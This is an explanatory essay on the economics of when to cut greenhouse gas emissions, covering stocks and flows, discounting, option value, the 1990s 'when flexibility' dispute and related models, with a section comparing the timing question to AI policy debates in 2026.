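# Wait or act early: what the climate economics dispute teaches about AI risk

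## The question of when to act, in climate policy and in AI policy

Economists have argued for about forty years over when to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Few of them dispute that burning coal, oil and gas warms the planet, or that warming does damage. But much of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide comes decades after someone emits it, nobody knows how large that damage will be, and preventing it costs money now. A government can wait and see, which means taking little costly action today and intending to act more strongly once people know more or cutting emissions becomes cheaper. Or it can act early and bear substantial costs before anyone knows the size of the harm. Economists and policy writers now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, and some of them draw on climate policy to answer it.

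Wait-and-see has been official policy in the United States. In February 2002 President George W. Bush proposed to slow the growth of US emissions and then, "as the science justifies", to stop and reverse it. That August, according to The Systems Thinker, a management newsletter, his science adviser John Marburger told a Senate panel that the consequences of warming could be quite severe and that very large changes would be necessary if warming turned out to be a problem. The administration stood by its policy at the same briefing. Whether the policy is consistent with Marburger's warning depends on how fast the climate responds once a government changes course.

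### Flows and stocks

Emissions are a flow, measured in tonnes per year. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is a stock, the part of all past emissions that oceans, plants and soils have not yet taken up. Warming depends on the stock. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, used a bathtub to explain the difference. When they wrote, emissions ran at about twice the rate of removal, like a tap that delivers 10 litres a minute into a tub whose drain removes 5. If the tap is turned down to 7, the water still rises, but by 2 litres a minute instead of 5. It stops rising only when the tap delivers no more than the drain removes.

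Most of the MIT graduate students in Sterman and Booth Sweeney's experiments believed that carbon dioxide concentrations could level off while emissions stayed above removal, which conservation of matter rules out. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that this mistake may explain public support for waiting better than impatience or doubt about the harm does. They may be right about the public, but the mistake can't fully explain why some economists favoured a slow start, since those economists' models included the accumulation of carbon dioxide.

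The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, found that stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at any level requires the world's emissions to peak and then decline. The lower the level, the sooner the peak and the faster the decline must be. Economists call this a stock problem because the harm depends on an accumulated total and hardly at all on what any single year adds to it. One year of delay changes the total very little, so a government can always conclude that waiting another year will do little harm, even though thirty such years change the total a great deal.

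### Reasons to wait

The best-known reason to wait is that people will know more later. A government that closes its coal plants and then learns that warming is mild can't get the plants back. The IPCC noted in the same assessment that no generation has to set policy for the whole century, because later generations can correct course as information comes in. It also said that rapid cuts risked reshaping power stations, factories and other equipment at great expense. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives "option value".

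A second argument for waiting is that people may be richer later. If income per person grows by 2 percent a year, it doubles in about 35 years and quadruples in about 70, when the same bill would take a quarter of the share of income it takes now. A society could also invest the money it would have spent on cutting emissions today in schools, roads or research, and the returns could pay for cuts later.

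In its 2001 assessment the IPCC laid out the remaining arguments for a modest start. Energy technologies improve even without climate policy, so a country that rushes to install today's version may be stuck with a poor one. When a power station reaches the end of its life, the extra cost of a clean replacement is only the difference in price between a clean plant and a dirty one. Scrapping the station halfway through its life also wastes the years it had left. Gradual change gives workers time to retrain. Oceans and plants also have longer to absorb a tonne of carbon emitted early in the century than one emitted late, so for a given final concentration the world can emit somewhat more in total if it emits sooner and makes deeper cuts afterwards.

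### Reasons to act early

The simplest argument for acting early is that emissions accumulate. Most of what the world emits during a delay remains in the accumulated stock, so meeting the original limit requires faster cuts later. If the limit turns out to be tighter than people thought, those cuts may have to be fast enough to force the early scrapping of equipment that the advocates of waiting hoped to avoid.

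Some of the harm is also irreversible on any timescale that matters to policy. Extinct species do not return, and an ice sheet that melts over centuries would take far longer to grow back. The oceans take decades to warm in response to a given concentration of greenhouse gases, so the damage people can see is less than the damage past emissions have already made unavoidable. Waiting until the harm is obvious therefore means acting too late, and the dispute is partly about how late.

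Several of the reasons for waiting also support acting early. Equipment wears out, but its replacement will run for decades, so a government that wants to use natural turnover has to influence what companies build from now on. Clean technology gets cheaper partly because firms build it, sell it and learn from their mistakes, so the price may not fall if nobody buys early. The IPCC listed both points and noted that strong early cuts preserve the option of holding concentrations at a low level with existing technology. Both approaches therefore have option value, since delay preserves the choice not to spend the money and early cuts preserve the choice of a cooler climate. Policymakers have to ask which choice would be harder to recover.

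The last argument for acting early is the risk of catastrophe. Warming could be far worse than the central estimate, and if the worst outcomes are bad enough, even a small chance of them could justify large costs now.

### How economists compare the two sides

Economists weigh these reasons against each other by expressing them in money. They start with abatement, which means cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Its cost varies widely. Insulating a draughty building may pay for itself, while making steel without coal is expensive. If a country makes the cheapest cuts first, each further tonne costs more to cut than the last.

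A carbon price is a charge on every tonne emitted, either through a tax or through permits that companies must buy. Suppose the price is $50. A factory that can avoid a tonne for $20 will do so and save $30, while a factory that would have to spend $80 will pay the charge instead. The government doesn't need to know anything about either factory, because each owner compares the price with the cost of cutting emissions. In the standard analysis, the best price equals the damage done by one more tonne, which economists call the social cost of carbon.

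Most of the damage from climate change lies in the future, while most of the costs of abatement fall now. To compare them, economists use a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they reduce future costs and benefits to get their present value. At 1 percent a year, $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $61 today, and at 5 percent it counts as about $9. So two economists who agree on every fact about the climate can still differ sevenfold on how much a society should pay to prevent that damage.

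An integrated assessment model puts all of this into one set of equations. In the model, the economy produces goods and emissions. Emissions add to the concentration of greenhouse gases, which raises the temperature. A damage equation converts the temperature into lost output, which leaves people less to consume and invest in the next period. The modeller then uses a computer to search for the path of abatement that gives the highest total discounted welfare over one or more centuries. The path comes with a carbon price for each year, so the model gives an answer to the question of when to act. That answer can be no more reliable than the damage equation and discount rate the modeller chose.

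### Nordhaus, Stern and Weitzman

William Nordhaus of Yale, who died on 30 October 2026 at 85, built DICE, the best-known of these models, by adding the climate to the theory of economic growth. He had learned that theory from his doctoral adviser, Robert Solow, as Agrawal recounts in *William Nordhaus*. Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for this work. He recommended a policy ramp, in which the carbon price starts low and rises steadily for decades.

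Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, led a 2006 review for the British government. He concluded that strong early cuts in emissions would cost far less than the damage they prevented. Nordhaus replied that this conclusion depended on a very low discount rate.

Martin Weitzman of Harvard thought that both men paid too much attention to the likely outcomes and too little to the fat tail of the probability distribution, where the probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The British magazine UnHerd summed up his view of climate policy as planetary fire insurance, since people insure their houses even though a fire is unlikely.

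Their disagreements affect the carbon prices that economists recommend to governments. In 2017, according to an obituary in Business Standard, Nordhaus put the best price at $30 a tonne, or about 27 cents on a US gallon of petrol, and conceded that the right figure could be anywhere between $6 and $93. *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy*, a more recent paper, puts the price at about $190 for 2025. The two figures are for different years, but a gradual increase over eight years would not raise the price from $30 to $190. Most of the gap must come from the modellers' assumptions about damage, risk and how much weight to give the future.

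### The same question about AI

Writers on AI policy have applied this dispute to AI. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, look to climate policy for lessons about AI that could threaten human survival. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, compares forty years of climate institutions with the much more limited response to AI. A 2026 essay in *Resources*, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, borrows most directly from the economists. Its author applies Weitzman's argument that an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong policy, calls AI "like climate change on steroids", and concludes that work to reduce the risk must begin immediately because some experts expect the danger within years. Judging how far the comparison holds requires examining the climate evidence first.

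The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, calls the same choice the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The worry about entrenchment resembles the old worry about installing the wrong energy technology, except that a country might be stuck with a law instead.

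Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, said in July 2026, "Waiting for certainty means arriving too late." He argues that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. Like the climate argument for acting early, his depends on how slowly some systems change, but he is concerned with institutions rather than oceans and power stations. He has a stake in the subject, though it is not obvious how it might bias him. He is on leave from the university to lead economic studies of transformative AI at Anthropic, one of the companies that develop it (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*).

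His remark accompanied a statement that he and three other economists had organised. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab released the four-sentence statement, *We Must Act Now*, on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 signatures, including sixteen from Nobel laureates. The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They say that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand the change and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. Two days later, Axios put the number of signatories at nearly 2,000 in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

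The statement is mainly about economics. The one risk it names is large-scale job displacement, and it does not mention catastrophe or call for slower AI development. This matters for timing because a government that acts late can still compensate many displaced workers, though at a higher price and after real hardship, while nobody can compensate for the outcomes the Resources essay warns about. Someone could accept either Korinek's warning about institutions or the argument from catastrophe and reject the other, and treating them as one position causes a good deal of confusion.

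The Decoder observed in *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn...* that the signatories named no policy measures and kept to "may" and "could" throughout. This helps explain how the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wants to redirect AI away from replacing people, could sign alongside executives of the companies he criticises. Nordhaus and Stern could likewise both have signed a statement that emissions matter if it named no carbon price.

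John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected to the whole idea because policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", as Axios quotes him. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. His argument is stronger than the usual case for waiting, which is that early action wastes money. If early rules can destroy a useful technology, then acting early is itself hard to reverse. The evidence available that July did little to settle the dispute. According to The Decoder, no study had yet shown a significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole. Cochrane could take this as a sign that policymakers did not know what they were regulating, while Korinek could argue that preparation has to start before such an effect is shown.

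Climate policy has a longer record than AI policy, so several claims on each side can now be checked against what happened. Waiting for knowledge makes sense only if the knowledge arrives in time to be used, and we can now ask whether it did. The plan to act strongly later assumes that late action still works. Advocates of both courses estimated the cost of delay, and some of those estimates can now be checked too. Early action also has to last, because a carbon price that one government introduces and the next repeals may achieve very little, however good the reasons for it were.

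## The 1990s dispute over when to cut emissions

Many emissions paths lead to the same final concentration of carbon dioxide. To stop at 550 parts per million, roughly twice the level before industrialisation, the world can start cutting at once and cut slowly, or let emissions grow for decades and then cut fast. Economists call this choice of timing "when flexibility". In the 1990s they disputed how much money it could save, while governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for developed countries. De Groot (2001), in *On the Optimal Timing of Reductions of CO2 Emissions*, traces much of the argument to a 1996 article in Nature, but a version of it had reached the White House in 1991.

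### A ten-year delay

In April 1990 Michael Schlesinger, a climate scientist at the University of Illinois, attended a White House conference on global change, where he heard two opposing policy positions. Neither seemed to rest on a scientific evaluation of the problem. Schlesinger and Jiang wrote in *A Phased‐in approach to greenhouse‐gas‐induced climatic change* that this prompted them to work out how urgent the problem was.

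In March 1991, Schlesinger and Jiang published *Revised projection of future greenhouse warming* in Nature. They used a simple model of the atmosphere and ocean to compare two 20-year transitions from business as usual to a scenario with less greenhouse gas, one starting ten years after the other. The delay had only a small effect on the warming they projected for 2100, whether they assumed that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 0.5°C or by 4.5°C.

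The difference in warming was less than 5 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Global Warming Action Seen Not Urgent* (1991). On 3 degrees of warming, that is less than 0.15 degrees. Schlesinger thought this left enough time to find out how sensitive the climate was before taking major action. People buy life insurance, he said, but not ten times more than they need. He said the result supported phasing in emission cuts rather than doing nothing. The two scientists called for a crash research programme so that the time would not be wasted.

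The first part of that message got more attention than the second. An official in George H. W. Bush's administration told the Los Angeles Times that the study appeared to justify the president's go-slow approach. *Keep Cool* (1991), in the libertarian magazine Reason, cited it as a sign that warming might be less severe than some scientists had believed.

Environmental groups objected that delay would make the eventual measures more expensive, which a comparison of temperatures could not rule out. John Firor of the National Center for Atmospheric Research expected that organising people to reduce emissions would take decades, so waiting ten years to begin "may be a perfectly sound calculation, but it is not a good political calculation". He doubted that a real government would start the transition on schedule in year ten and complete it, as happens in Schlesinger and Jiang's delay scenario.

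### The case for cutting later

The IPCC's scientific working group had drawn illustrative paths that would stabilise carbon dioxide at 350, 450, 550, 650 and 750 parts per million. It had not considered whether the implied emissions were a realistic way to move away from fossil fuels. In *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) drew new paths that took account of the world economy, though only qualitatively. Emissions on these paths followed business as usual for longer and then fell more steeply. On the 550 path, they rose for forty years from just under 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year to about 11 billion, dropped by about 2 billion over the next forty years, and fell faster after that.

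Their four reasons for preferring a later start also appear in the general case for waiting: equipment turns over slowly, technology gets cheaper, oceans and plants have longer to absorb early emissions, and money earns a return in the meantime. Later research on carbon budgets greatly weakened the argument about absorption.

Richels, Edmonds, Gruenspecht and Wigley explained the return on capital with an example at a March 1996 workshop, whose proceedings appeared as *Climate Change* (1996), edited by Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues. If removing a tonne of carbon costs $100 in any year and investments earn 5 percent a year after inflation, someone who wants to remove a tonne in 1996 has to spend $100, while someone willing to wait until 2020 can invest $31 in 1996 and let it grow to $100.

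Richels and colleagues then estimated the savings with four models of energy and the economy. In their base case, the rich countries of the OECD brought emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, cut them by another 20 percent by 2010 and held them there. By 2020 this cost those countries about 2.4 percent of output a year. The modellers next let each OECD region choose when to make its cuts, as long as its total emissions up to 2050 stayed the same. In every model, the cheapest path postponed some of the cuts.

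Combining flexibility over when to cut emissions with international trade in emission rights reduced the cost by more than 80 percent. Trade alone reduced it by well over half, so waiting accounts for only part of the saving. A government could have achieved much of the saving by immediately paying for cheap cuts in poorer countries.

They also wrote that their reasons for shifting some cuts into the future cannot "be used as an excuse for deferring these reductions indefinitely". A fixed total of emissions eventually runs out, and in their own test it was too small for the OECD to put off cutting altogether. The cheapest path in that test lay between the base case and business as usual. Delay was only part of their policy, because they also wanted governments to invest in substitutes for fossil fuels during the years of lighter cuts.

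### Energy systems that change slowly

Michael Grubb, then at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, replied at the same workshop. He accepted that the models favoured delay, given what their builders had put into them, but objected that the builders had included most of the reasons for waiting and few of the reasons for starting early. Wigley protested that the Nature article was mainly scientific and contained no economic modelling. Grubb printed the protest in a footnote and explained that he had singled the article out because its economic claims had received so much political attention.

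Grubb pointed out that some emission cuts are much cheaper than others. The prospect of cheaper solar power in 2020 was a good reason to postpone buying solar panels, but not to postpone insulating a building when insulation was already cheap. He doubted that making the cheap cuts steadily would cost much more than doing research first and then cutting emissions rapidly. He also doubted that technology would get cheaper on its own while buyers waited.

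Grubb argued that the long life of equipment, his opponents' reason for waiting, was a reason to act early. For emissions to rise by 4 billion tonnes, people would have to build the power stations, mines and vehicles that emit them. He calculated that, including replacements for worn-out equipment, the late path to 550 meant building at least as much carbon-emitting equipment over a few decades as the whole world then possessed. Later generations would have to replace the additional equipment with carbon-free sources. He thought it cheaper to influence each new investment as it was made.

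Discounting also counted both for and against delay, because delay postpones the cost of abatement but brings forward some of the climate damage. By Grubb's estimate, carbon dioxide's warming influence would grow about 30 percent faster between 2000 and 2050 on the late path to 550 than on the IPCC's path. Richels and colleagues had called the climate difference between their own paths negligible, which doesn't conflict with Grubb's estimate. They compared levels of temperature and sea level on two paths that differed only in when the OECD made its cuts before 2050, while Grubb compared rates of change on two paths for the whole world. Grubb's point matters if fast change itself harms ecosystems and farmers, which he thought plausible but could not quantify.

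In most models of the period, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year depended mainly on how far emissions were below business as usual. Grubb, Chapuis and Ha-Duong (1995), in *The economics of changing course*, added a cost that depended on how fast a country was changing. They assumed an energy system that can adapt to almost anything in the long run but is expensive to change quickly. They found that in such a system, a given delay can cost several times as much as in a conventional model, and larger near-term cuts are worthwhile.

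Grubb has made the same criticism of Nordhaus's model, DICE, in recent years. In its default form, DICE has no such inertia and low-carbon technology gets cheaper with time, so the best level of spending starts small and rises steadily. Grubb, Lange and colleagues argue in *Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy* that this conventional result is a special case that holds only when inertia and similar features are insignificant. However, the reasons for acting early do not always reinforce each other. Schwoon and Tol put inertia and learning from experience into one model and found that the learning had little effect on early cuts and might even reduce them.

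### An unknown limit

Both sides had so far mostly compared paths to a CO2 concentration chosen in advance, but no government in the 1990s knew which concentration would be safe. In *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement* (1997), Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade asked how much to cut emissions before that was known.

In their model the cost of abatement in any year is proportional to

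*x*² + *D*²*A*²

where *x* is the share of emissions cut, *A* is the amount by which that share rises in the year, and *D* is a number of years that measures inertia. Suppose that the world has cut emissions by 20 percent and is deepening the cut by 1 percentage point a year. With *D* at 20 years the two terms are equal, so half of the cost comes from the speed of the change. With *D* at 50 years, speed accounts for 86 percent of it. Doubling the pace quadruples the second term, which is why a compressed transition is so expensive in this model.

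A *D* of 20 years roughly matches the turnover of appliances, cars, power stations and refineries. But Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 50 years at least as realistic, because new energy sources had historically taken about that long to grow from 1 percent to half of their potential, and roads and cities last even longer. They ran the model with both values and with discount rates of 3 and 5 percent. The limit was known from the start in one set of runs, while in the other it was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 parts per million, and the world learned which in 2020 or, in a single run, in 2035.

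| Limit (parts per million) | Cheapest cut in 2020 | Extra cost if cuts start in 2020 instead of 1997, *D* = 20 | Extra cost, *D* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450, known | 19–24% | 25–32% | 70–72% |
| 550, known | 3–7% | 2–3% | 8–10% |
| 650, known (one run) | 3% | not reported | 4% |
| 450, 550 or 650, learned in 2020 | 9–14% | not reported | not reported |
| 450, 550 or 650, learned in 2035 (one run) | 21% | not reported | not reported |

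In the model, if the limit was known to be 550 ppm, a small cut in 2020 was enough and a delay of more than twenty years added at most 10 percent to the total cost, which supported Wigley, Richels and Edmonds. If the limit was known to be 450 ppm, the same delay was expensive. When the limit was unknown but averaged 550 ppm, the best cut in 2020 was two to three times as large as when it was known to be 550 ppm.

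Across otherwise identical runs, making the limit uncertain had the largest effect, raising the best cut in 2020 by 6 or 7 percentage points. Lowering the discount rate from 5 percent to 3 added 2 or 3 points, and raising inertia from 20 years to 50 added only 1 or 2. The case for early cuts still depends on some inertia, because if changing course had no cost, the world could wait to learn the limit and then switch to the right path. But once inertia is at 20 years, raising it further mainly makes delay more expensive and has little effect on the best early cut.

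The uncertainty about the limit matters mainly because there is a one-in-three chance that it is 450. With high inertia, the best cut in 2020 was 20 to 24 percent for a known limit of 450, 4 to 7 percent for 550, and 3 percent in the single run for 650. The ranges reflect different discount rates. These cuts average 9 to 11 percent, not far below the 11 to 14 percent that was best when the limit was unknown. If the three possible limits had been 550, 650 and 750, the case for early cuts would probably have been much weaker. According to Dumas (2004), early assessments similarly called for significant short-run cuts to meet a target of 450 or below, but found that a delay of a decade or two cost little for targets above 550.

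Much of the apparently economic dispute was therefore about which concentrations a government should take seriously. Grubb argued that if the world followed the late path to 550 ppm until 2020 and then learned that it had to stay below 450, it would have to dismantle or transform more than two-thirds of its carbon-emitting infrastructure within thirty years. Starting early and then learning that 650 was safe would waste money, but he judged that loss much smaller unless the early programme was drastic. Other economists formally modelled what such learning is worth, and they did not all agree that it favours early cuts.

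### The timing argument at Kyoto

In the 1992 climate convention, developed countries agreed to try to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In Berlin in 1995, governments declared this inadequate and agreed to approve further commitments for developed countries at their 1997 conference in Kyoto. Richels and colleagues wrote for these negotiators. They advised letting countries cut emissions wherever and whenever it was cheapest. To make the timing flexible, they suggested limiting each country's cumulative emissions and letting the country decide how to spread them over time.

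They also estimated the cost of two weaker versions of the 20 percent cut. Postponing the cut by ten years reduced losses in the first two decades of the new century but made little difference after that. Holding emissions at 1990 levels instead lowered the cost by 30 to 60 percent. They had not tried to value the additional warming, and said governments would have to weigh it against this saving.

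In the year of the conference, Ha-Duong and colleagues complained that many people took the work of Wigley, Richels and Edmonds as support for only modest near-term cuts. They opened their own article by pointing to the coming negotiation.

The Kyoto Protocol gave the advocates of flexibility part of what they wanted. Developed countries agreed to bring emissions to an average of 5.2 percent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012, which gave companies more than a decade to adjust. The protocol also let countries pay for cuts elsewhere. De Groot reports that one justification for the gradual timetable was that it spared firms from replacing equipment quickly. But the negotiators set no targets for the years after 2012 and no limit on cumulative emissions. The low cost of the late path depended on such a limit, which would have forced steep cuts later.

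### Promises that later governments have to keep

A model that searches for the cheapest path over a century assumes that whoever makes the plan also carries it out, but real plans pass from one government to the next. Suppose a government in 1996 had adopted the late path and promised steep cuts from 2020. Its successor in 2020 would have the same reasons to wait, because capital would still earn a return, better technology would still be on its way, and the newest power stations would have decades left to run. The only reason not to wait would be the shrinking emissions allowance, which the successor could enlarge by raising the target to 650 parts per million.

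The $31 example has the same weakness. The calculation is correct, but somebody has to invest the money and then spend the proceeds on removing carbon. If a government leaves the $31 with taxpayers, the country may well be richer in 2020, but nobody will have set the money aside and the government will still have to raise $100.

De Groot notes that a promise of strict future policy often fails to change behaviour because the public does not believe it. This undermines the argument from equipment turnover in particular. A late start is cheap if firms expect the later cuts and stop building coal plants in time, but if they doubt the promise, they keep building, which makes the promise costlier to keep. Inertia makes matters worse. In *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints*, Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong found that differences in inertia between sectors matter especially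 after a twenty-year delay, or when planners have underestimated the growth of transport.

Richard Tol, an economist who has often criticised expensive climate policy, examined the problem in *Short-Term Decisions Under Long-Term Uncertainty* (Tol, 1997). He supposed that today's policymakers want to limit total emissions over a long period but that their successors might be less ambitious. He found that today's policymakers should then cut more. Early action becomes more important relative to late action if they want to meet the limit with a given probability, but the shape of the best path hardly changes if they want to meet it on average. In both cases, reaching a long-term goal costs substantially more without the full cooperation of later governments.

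Advocates of early cuts also face some of this difficulty. A later government can repeal an early carbon price, and Ha-Duong and colleagues also assumed that the world would cut faster after 2020 if the limit proved to be 450. Even so, a country that has already cut by 10 percent leaves later governments less to do than one that has not begun. Goulder (2020) argues that after a long delay the necessary cuts may cost so much that politicians and voters refuse to make them, leading to severe climate change instead of a cheap transition.

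Richels and colleagues recognized this problem and asked how countries could be kept on "a credible path toward fulfilling commitments". They proposed national plans, periodic reviews and milestones for developing new technology. Those milestones would be useful only if they came well before the steep cuts, while a country that had fallen behind still had time to catch up. A plan for late cuts that other governments and investors could believe would therefore have included some costly action at the start.

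## When the prospect of learning justifies waiting

If later governments will act as strongly as today's government hopes, the case for waiting depends on what they will have learned by then and how much harm they will still be able to prevent. Economists first worked out this argument in the 1970s for decisions about land, where it favoured protecting the environment. In climate policy, it can favour either waiting or acting early.

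### The value of an open choice

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Development can be postponed but not reversed. They showed that the chance to learn more therefore adds to the value of preservation, even for a decision-maker indifferent to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

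Suppose, for example, that a road is worth 50 and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 0 or 90, with equal probability. The forest is worth 45 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the road. But suppose the planner can learn the forest's value by waiting a year, at a cost of 5. The planner can then build the road if the forest is worth 0 and keep the forest if it is worth 90. Waiting therefore yields 70 on average, or 65 after subtracting the cost of the delay, compared with 50 from building at once.

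This gain is the option value, which many economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It disappears if the planner will know no more next year than today. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the 1974 analysis by Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive with time, whatever anyone did with the land. That assumption is harder to make about the climate, because people will learn some of what they want to know only by watching the planet warm.

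### When waiting pays

The same reasoning can justify delay in climate policy. In another invented example, acting now costs 30 and prevents all harm. The harm is 200 with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise, so the average harm from never acting is 40. If nobody would ever learn more, the government should therefore act now.

Now suppose that by waiting, the government learns whether the harm is real. If it isn't, the government spends nothing. If it is, the government acts late at a cost of 45 and prevents 90 percent of the harm, leaving harm of 20. Waiting therefore costs 0.2 × (45 + 20) = 13 on average. That is less than half the cost of acting now, even though late action is more expensive and less effective, because in four cases out of five the government never has to act.

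If late action prevents only 40 percent of the harm, harm of 120 remains. Waiting then costs 0.2 × (45 + 120) = 33, and the government should act now. Waiting and acting now cost the same when late action prevents 47.5 percent of the harm. The case for waiting is less sensitive to the price of late action. If late action still prevents 90 percent of the harm, its price could nearly triple, from 45 to 130, before waiting became the worse choice.

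Both calculations assume that the truth arrives in time. Return to the case in which late action prevents 90 percent of the harm, but suppose that the truth arrives in time only with probability *q*. If it does not, the government has to choose without it. Acting late would then cost 45 plus an average of 4 in remaining harm, so it does better to do nothing and accept an average loss of 40. Waiting costs

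13*q* + 40(1 − *q*)

on average, which is less than 30 only if *q* exceeds 10/27, or about 0.37. A government can therefore be right to wait even if the knowledge will probably come too late, provided that late action works well when the knowledge does come. If late action prevents only 40 percent of the harm, waiting loses even when the truth is certain to arrive.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

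In Henry's forest, only building is irreversible. In climate policy, both acting and waiting are partly irreversible, because a country cannot recover the money it spends on replacing coal plants, which economists call a sunk cost, or the carbon dioxide it emits while it waits. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between these two irreversibilities. A society that expects to learn may want to emit less today, to avoid environmental damage it cannot reverse, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid spending that turns out to be wasted.

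Robert Pindyck, an MIT economist, has long studied investments that firms cannot undo. In *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (2020), he illustrates the tension in a model with two decisions forty years apart. Each time, the world either spends nothing or spends 6 percent of GDP to cut its emissions from 10 units to 2. Carbon dioxide does no damage before the second decision. By then everyone will know whether it is harmless or seriously harmful, and Pindyck gives each outcome a probability of one half.

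In the first version, half of the early emissions leave the air before the second decision. Cutting emissions now reduces the average later loss from 11.5 percent of GDP to 7 percent. This gain of 4.5 percent is less than the 6 percent that the cuts cost, so the world should wait. Pindyck then changes one assumption at a time.

| Early emissions still in the air after forty years | Cost of cutting emissions, each time | Gain from cutting now | Better choice |
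|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6% of GDP | 4.5% of GDP | Wait |
| All | 6% of GDP | 7.5% of GDP | Cut now |
| All | 8% of GDP | about 8% of GDP | Either |

The versions in which emissions never leave the air are closer to how climate scientists now describe warming, which depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. But a modest increase in the cost of cutting emissions is enough to cancel the advantage of acting now. Pindyck says nobody knows which irreversibility dominates in the real world, because the cost of deep cuts and the damage from warming are too uncertain. Saphores and Carr found that emissions should fall immediately if uncertainty is large enough. When it is small, the two irreversibilities have opposing effects and there is no simple result.

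Pindyck does think uncertainty favours early cuts for a separate reason, their value as insurance. In his illustration, a guaranteed 2°C of warming costs 4 percent of GDP, while a one-in-four chance of 8°C, which is the same warming on average, costs 10 percent. People would pay to avoid that gamble even if they never expected to learn anything, whereas option value depends on what they expect to learn.

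### Why learning can favour smaller cuts now

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade found that the world should cut emissions more in the near term when it does not know the safe concentration than when it does. Their comparison measured the effect of uncertainty. Measuring the effect of learning requires keeping the uncertainty the same and comparing a world that will discover the truth before its next decision with one that won't. Webster (2000) made this comparison in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* and reviewed earlier attempts.

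Webster credits Kolstad and Ulph and Ulph (1997) with noticing that past emissions constrain a later government only if it would want to undo them. Suppose the world emits 10 units before it learns how harmful they are. If it then discovers that the best total is 15, it can emit another 5, and if the best total is 11, it can emit one more. Its earlier emissions constrain it only if the best total is below 10. If that total is 7, for example, it would want to take 3 units back out of the air. The first 10 units may still do a great deal of damage, and today's government should take that into account whether or not anyone expects to learn more.

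In both sets of models, the damage was never severe enough for a later government to want emissions below zero, so the irreversibility of emissions had no effect. The sunk cost of abatement still mattered. If countries build expensive clean equipment and then learn that warming is mild, they will wish they had built less, and the prospect of learning this is a reason to build less now. Ulph and Ulph found that the prospect of learning justified smaller early cuts and Nordhaus (1994) found that it justified larger ones, but both effects were close to zero.

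The argument about undoing past emissions assumes that the world can stop emitting as soon as it learns the truth. Suppose instead that existing power stations and vehicles will emit another 4 units before anyone can replace them at a reasonable cost. The total then cannot stay below 14, and the world will regret its early emissions if the best total is lower. The slow turnover of equipment that Grubb emphasised therefore makes irreversible emissions more likely to matter, even if the world never wants to remove carbon from the air.

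Webster derived a more general condition. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be emissions now and later, and let *C*₂ be the total cost of damage and abatement in the later period. If

∂²*C*₂ / ∂*x*₁∂*x*₂ = 0

then the best level of emissions now is the same whether or not the world will learn the truth. The condition means that today's emissions do not change the cost or benefit of emitting one more tonne later. They may add to later damage, but by an amount that no later decision can alter, so it makes no difference how well informed that decision will be.

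When today's emissions do affect later choices, the prospect of learning can justify either larger or smaller cuts now. Webster explains the direction by comparing the regret of having spent too much if damage proves low with the regret of having cut too little if it proves high. He expects learning to favour larger early cuts when damage is probably low but has a small chance of being very high. The invented example with a 0.2 chance of harm has such odds, yet learning favours waiting there because action is all or nothing. A government that could never learn more would already have acted in full, so learning cannot justify doing more.

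Webster then tested the effect in an MIT model of the economy and climate. The rich countries chose how fast their emissions could grow from 2010 to 2019, and then chose again for the rest of the century. In one case, they learned between the two choices how sensitive the climate was, how quickly the oceans absorbed heat and carbon, and how costly the damage would be. This knowledge had a 94 percent chance of changing their second choice. Yet the prospect of learning it did not change their first choice, which was to impose no limits.

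Varying the discount rate from 0 to 10 percent or lengthening the first period to forty years almost never changed this result. In one of the few cases where learning mattered, it favoured stricter early limits, but only when Webster assumed an 85 percent chance of high climate sensitivity, an 85 percent chance of slow ocean uptake and at least a 95 percent chance of high damage.

Such results count against the claim that governments should do less now because they will know more later, but they are weaker evidence that learning does not matter in the real world. Webster attributes them to the fact that decisions in one period of his model had little effect on choices in the next, and he says that most climate and economic models leave out potentially important effects of this kind. For example, early cuts can make later cuts cheaper by encouraging new technology, and equipment built during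 a delay can make later cuts more expensive.

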